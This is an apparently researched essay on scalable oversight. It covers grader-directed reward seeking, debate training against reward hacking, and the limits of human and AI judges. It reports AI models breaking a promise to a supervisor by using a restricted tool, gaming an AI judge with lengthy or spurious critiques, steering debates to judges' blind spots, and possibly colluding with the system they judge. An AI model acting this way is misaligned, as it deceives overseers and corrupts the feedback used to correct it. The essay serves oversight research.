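1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards one behaviour and that users or developers want the opposite.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

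If the copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model is giving the grader more weight than the other party. The team applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on questions of coding style. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional regulation against one another, the differences between copies changed much less over the run.

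Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often the model broke its promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
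| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what the documents said about the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one coding-style choice, the difference in the grader's favour was 86 points for this model and 33 points for the original model.

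The grader in these documents is automated and the experiment involved no human raters, so it does not show that the model had learned to exploit laypeople. The versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But the result raises a problem for anyone who tests a model with the same kind of judgment used to train it. A good score could mean that the model does what its developers want, or only what it expects the grader to reward.

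### Debate as a training method

Adding an opponent during training could make a judge's errors harder to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward instead of human raters. The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

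The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers used these answers to measure accuracy but did not show them to the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts. The copy that wrote the solution, the solver, was rewarded with the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Training improved the model in both roles.

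| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

Two percentage points is a modest improvement, and the paper acknowledges that its statistical method overstates how certain the difference is. The results after accuracy peaked matter more. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. A developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

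The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The limits prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect the critic to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

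Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one at a time. This was a preliminary test with an AI judge, but it suggests a risk for RLHF, which commonly relies on such comparisons. Asking the model to write its solution in short numbered steps also made the problem worse. When the researchers weakened the judge further, a critique alone gave less protection, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored much of that protection.

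The judge in these debates was an AI that could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, an advantage that laypeople often lack. Human judges became more accurate after reading debates in some experiments, but those debaters were not learning from the judges' verdicts. The DeepMind result also covers only mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. Debate may work less well on subjects where judges find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

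Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source, will learn to exploit its flaws unless something counteracts this. Human raters can learn from experience, but a reward model trained on their past judgments stays fixed until the developer updates it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most of the reward in future, while people write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the method. The auditors would still have to recognise errors that had already convinced the judge, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled too.

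## What oversight schemes assume about the human judge

Every scheme for supervising AI through human judgment depends on people judging something correctly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI's part. In each debate, two people who know a subject would try to convince a layperson, and one of them would lie.

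Irving and Askell first held an informal debate with experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out would reach better verdicts, while one who welcomes biased arguments would teach the debaters to supply them. Debate would then work only if the judge's ability exceeded some threshold, though they called this an intuition and warned that the threshold might vary by question. They hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", much like the amateurs identified through forecasting tournaments who predict world events better than many professionals.

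In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI looked for ways to help non-expert evaluators get correct answers from experts, work they describe in *Writeup*. Seven years after Irving and Askell's appeal, the subject still needs more research. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in training "strikingly under-examined".

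### What each scheme asks of people

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original debate proposal, ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, so they can rate the robot directly. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice, an AI can learn to point them out. But the AI's criticism may also be wrong in a way the judge can't see, and so may the reply to it. Debate lets this exchange continue until the judge can decide.

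Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers.

| Scheme | What the person decides | What the scheme needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Whether an answer is good | Recognising a wrong answer on sight |
| AI critiques | Whether an alleged flaw is real and serious | Telling a real flaw from a spurious objection |
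| Splitting the task | The answer to each small question | Getting nearly every piece right, often without seeing the whole |
| Debate | Which side is right | Following the dispute and judging its last point correctly |

In the best case, the judge of a debate has to do very little. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this within that half, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to test whether that number is prime.

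Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Direct judging covers problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). With ideal debaters, debate covers every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took (PSPACE). The proof assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether lying to a human judge is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must also have something to check, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

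Human judges make mistakes that the proof doesn't account for. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates between people that judges had decided wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round. Some debates had more than one of these problems.

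Giving judges smaller tasks does not necessarily make their verdicts reliable either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Saunders and colleagues later found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

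### How errors combine

If a conclusion needs 20 independent judgments and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

People would need to be about 99.5% reliable on each piece to get all 20 right nine times out of ten. A deductive argument cannot tolerate a wrong piece, but some schemes can, because a mistake in one place may not change the conclusion or may conflict with the other answers.

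The obvious remedy is to give each of the 20 questions to several people and take the majority answer. The table shows the chance of getting all 20 right when each person is 95% reliable. In the middle column, half of each person's errors fall on questions that everybody gets wrong.

| People per question | Errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
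| 3 | 86% | 58% | 36% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 36% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 60% | 36% |

Having five people judge each question almost solves the problem if their errors are independent, but when half the errors are shared, adding any number of people beyond three gains about two points.

AI judges show how strong this dependence can be. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in panels made up of copies of one model. On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) shows what this does to a vote. If the errors of K judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their votes reduces random variation only as much as

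K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. However large K becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.66, an unlimited panel is worth about one and a half independent judges, and at 0.97 it is worth barely more than one.

Using a panel of different models as judges helps less than one might expect. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* was 89.61% accurate, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one model was confidently wrong. A jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

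Van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw (2014), in *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, found that having more than one person judge a criminal case reduced errors effectively, and that the group did not need to discuss every case. But this finding is about weighing uncertain evidence in criminal cases, where nobody had trained an opponent to find the judges' weaknesses.

### Counting what a check is worth

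A person can also make several different checks on one claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, calculates how much protection this gives when both the checks and the person are imperfect. A person questions an AI about a claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Two numbers describe each check:

- q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly;
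- c, a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always passes. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), so after n checks

false acceptance ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

A true claim survives all n checks with probability at least cⁿ, provided the AI answers every question adequately.

Suppose that a correct check catches half of all false claims and the person carries out 95% of checks correctly. After five checks, at most 4% of false claims get through, but a true claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of being accepted. After 20 checks, almost no false claims get through, but that guarantee falls to the same 36% as before. More checking therefore reduces the risk of accepting false claims but raises the risk of rejecting true ones, and both risks are higher when the reviewer is tired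 or rushed.

Several small checks can work better than one large one. In an example from the paper, a person verifies a matrix multiplication either by redoing it or by running five quick randomised tests that together take the same effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong results and at least 90% of correct ones.

| | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|
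| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets, but this result depends on the mental load assumed for doing the full multiplication. If that load is halved, redoing the multiplication also meets both targets. The paper's simulations used AI models in place of people, and nobody has yet measured c for human reviewers in this setting.

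The limit on q is even harder to obtain because it has to hold however cleverly the AI answers. This is possible when the task has a known structure. In the paper's main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against a complete list of requirements, drawing one at random each time. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, a single check misses the problem 99% of the time, even if it is done perfectly. The organiser would need about 300 random draws to bring false acceptance below 5%, so going through the whole list once would take fewer checks. An opponent who pointed out the broken requirement would save nearly all of this work, which is the main attraction of debate and critiques.

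An essay about history or an analysis of a contract has no complete list of requirements. The proof also requires the limits on q and c to hold at every step, whatever happened earlier, although the checks don't have to be independent. A reviewer who has misunderstood a legal term will probably misapply it in every check where it appears, so a c of 95% measured across many reviewers would not protect that reviewer from repeating the mistake.

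### Judges who share a blind spot

If people are systematically wrong about a question, asking more people won't correct the error. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes how a debate procedure might instead reach the conclusion through other questions that people can answer correctly.

The assumption that people are wrong about only a small share of questions depends on which questions they are asked. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained to win have a reason to look for that 1%. If they steer half of all debates there, the judge will be wrong about half the time, even though the 1% figure was accurate. Error rates measured on ordinary material, including every rate from the news experiments, are open to this objection.

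UK AISI sketches a defence in which the debater attacking a claim may overrule the human's answer on a small, fixed share of questions. The defender can then win only with an argument that still holds if those answers are wrong. A commenter on the post asks how to set that share without knowing the right answers. One reply is to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer some of the questions. Another, which its proposer admits "isn't amazing", is to raise the share until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly.

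Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking.

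Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas. When panels made up of copies of one AI model discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in starting with the correct belief abandoned it more often than a judge who was alone in starting with a mistaken belief corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. This fits the theory, but the panels also differed in the personas the researchers assigned. The debaters had to defend statements the researchers had chosen, so they could not search for a weak spot, and the experiment did not test the attack that Voudouris describes.

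Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, study debates that split a problem into smaller ones for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an argument into so many plausible pieces that the honest side can't find the faulty one in time. The paper's protocol reduces this risk under certain assumptions, but it still relies on the person judging the final pieces correctly.

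### Whether findings about news carry over

There are good reasons to doubt that people who misjudge news would do equally badly with AI answers. Many of the news raters worked quickly for a few cents per item. An AI developer can pay more, allow more time, test its raters and keep the best. The evidence about some news stories also conflicts with a rater's political loyalties, which is less of a problem with a question about plumbing. Raters can also question an AI, which they can't do with a headline. They can ask for its sources or a simpler explanation, or have a second AI look for mistakes.

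Other differences make overseeing AI harder than checking news. Lateral reading works because somebody has usually written about a news publisher, but there may be no outside source to check an AI's analysis of a private document against. Political loyalties can help a balanced crowd because the two sides' mistakes partly cancel. If nearly everyone finds the same wrong answer about drug interactions plausible, their mistakes won't cancel.

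Experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that better raters, more time and the chance to ask questions are not enough for non-experts to judge AI output well. Neither the selected freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers nor the people who cross-examined GPT-3.5 did better than someone who always deferred to the AI.

Irving and Askell's criteria for a good debate experiment are questions with known answers, plausible falsehoods, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts that the judge can check. Headline studies meet the first two criteria but have no debaters. They are therefore fairly direct evidence about how people rate answers unaided, but they provide little evidence about whether a critic or an opposing debater would help them judge better.

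The percentages from news studies should not carry over to AI oversight, because they depend on the items, the pay and the response format. The conditions for success seem more general: people did well when independent evidence existed and they looked at it, and badly when they could judge only by the presentation. I expect the second situation to be more common with advanced AI, though no experiment has compared the same people on news and AI answers of matched difficulty.

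### Questions on which experts disagree

Splitting a task helps only if someone can judge the pieces. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those where human judgment is systematically flawed.

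According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing proposals for debate, amplification and similar schemes split a hard question into smaller ones and assume that a single person can answer each clearly and correctly. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't release it and wait to see whether it does serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree about that as well as about the overall decision. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole, but it isn't yet known whether they are in safety research.

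Combining the pieces into an overall judgment is also hard. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, but each had a 50% chance of giving that result even if the system were dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance that a dangerous system would pass all ten is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in two. Each study could still be sound on its own terms, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

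Scientists have often corrected mistakes they shared. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments can't depend on this kind of correction, because developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Irving and Askell were more hopeful about disagreement, suggesting that an AI which detects that a question divides people can usually wait, or hand the question back for more discussion. That works only if the AI detects the disagreement and the developer can accept the delay.

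### Results that a machine can check

In mathematics, an AI can write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people no longer have to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

A person who misjudged only one line in a thousand would still make about ten mistakes in a proof of 10,000 lines. Fatigue and elegant writing don't affect the proof checker Lean.

A computer can correctly verify a theorem that isn't quite the one people wanted, so people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes this risk for systems that translate informal proofs into formal ones. For a famous conjecture, many specialists can read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. A layperson can then find out who has certified it, as a fact-checker would.

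Few of the questions people ask an AI can be stated exactly in formal terms. A test can show that a program gives the expected output, but not that the customer asked for the right program. Machine checking therefore replaces the human judge on some important tasks, but people still have to judge the tasks that are hardest to specify, where their judgments are also hardest to score.

### Whether to keep lay judges

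Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker was already more accurate than its lay raters, and newer models have widened the gap on factual questions. The case for replacing laypeople on such questions is strong, and AI raters are also cheaper and can read far more. Irving and colleagues expected from the start that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so they proposed training models to predict the human verdict. They argued that these models would not need to be as capable as the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

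The main argument for keeping human judges is that they make different errors from the AI system they are judging. An AI judge may share that system's errors, especially if the same company trained both. The human advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because researchers who tried to combine human and AI verdicts across many tasks could not reliably tell which to believe.

Security is another reason to use a human judge, because an AI judge might deliberately favour the system it is supervising. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical paper, warned that debaters would have reasons to cooperate if one side's gain were not the other's loss. It is harder for an AI to coordinate secretly with a person. But a person who approves almost everything offers little protection against sabotage, and may give a developer false confidence that somebody is checking.

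When the question is which of two replies a grieving person would find more comforting, or how to weigh privacy against convenience, ordinary people's views are part of what the developer is trying to learn. Accuracy against an expert label is therefore the wrong test for such judgments. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" as a separate problem from people's limited ability to verify expert work. An AI can predict people's answers, but someone has to keep asking people in order to check whether the predictions are still right.

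A developer could therefore let AI raters do most of the factual checking and still pay laypeople to say what they want from a system and to do checks they have been shown to be capable of, such as comparing a quotation with its source. Experts would check specialist facts in a random sample of all cases, including those where every AI rater agrees, because checking only the cases where AI raters disagree would miss the errors they share.
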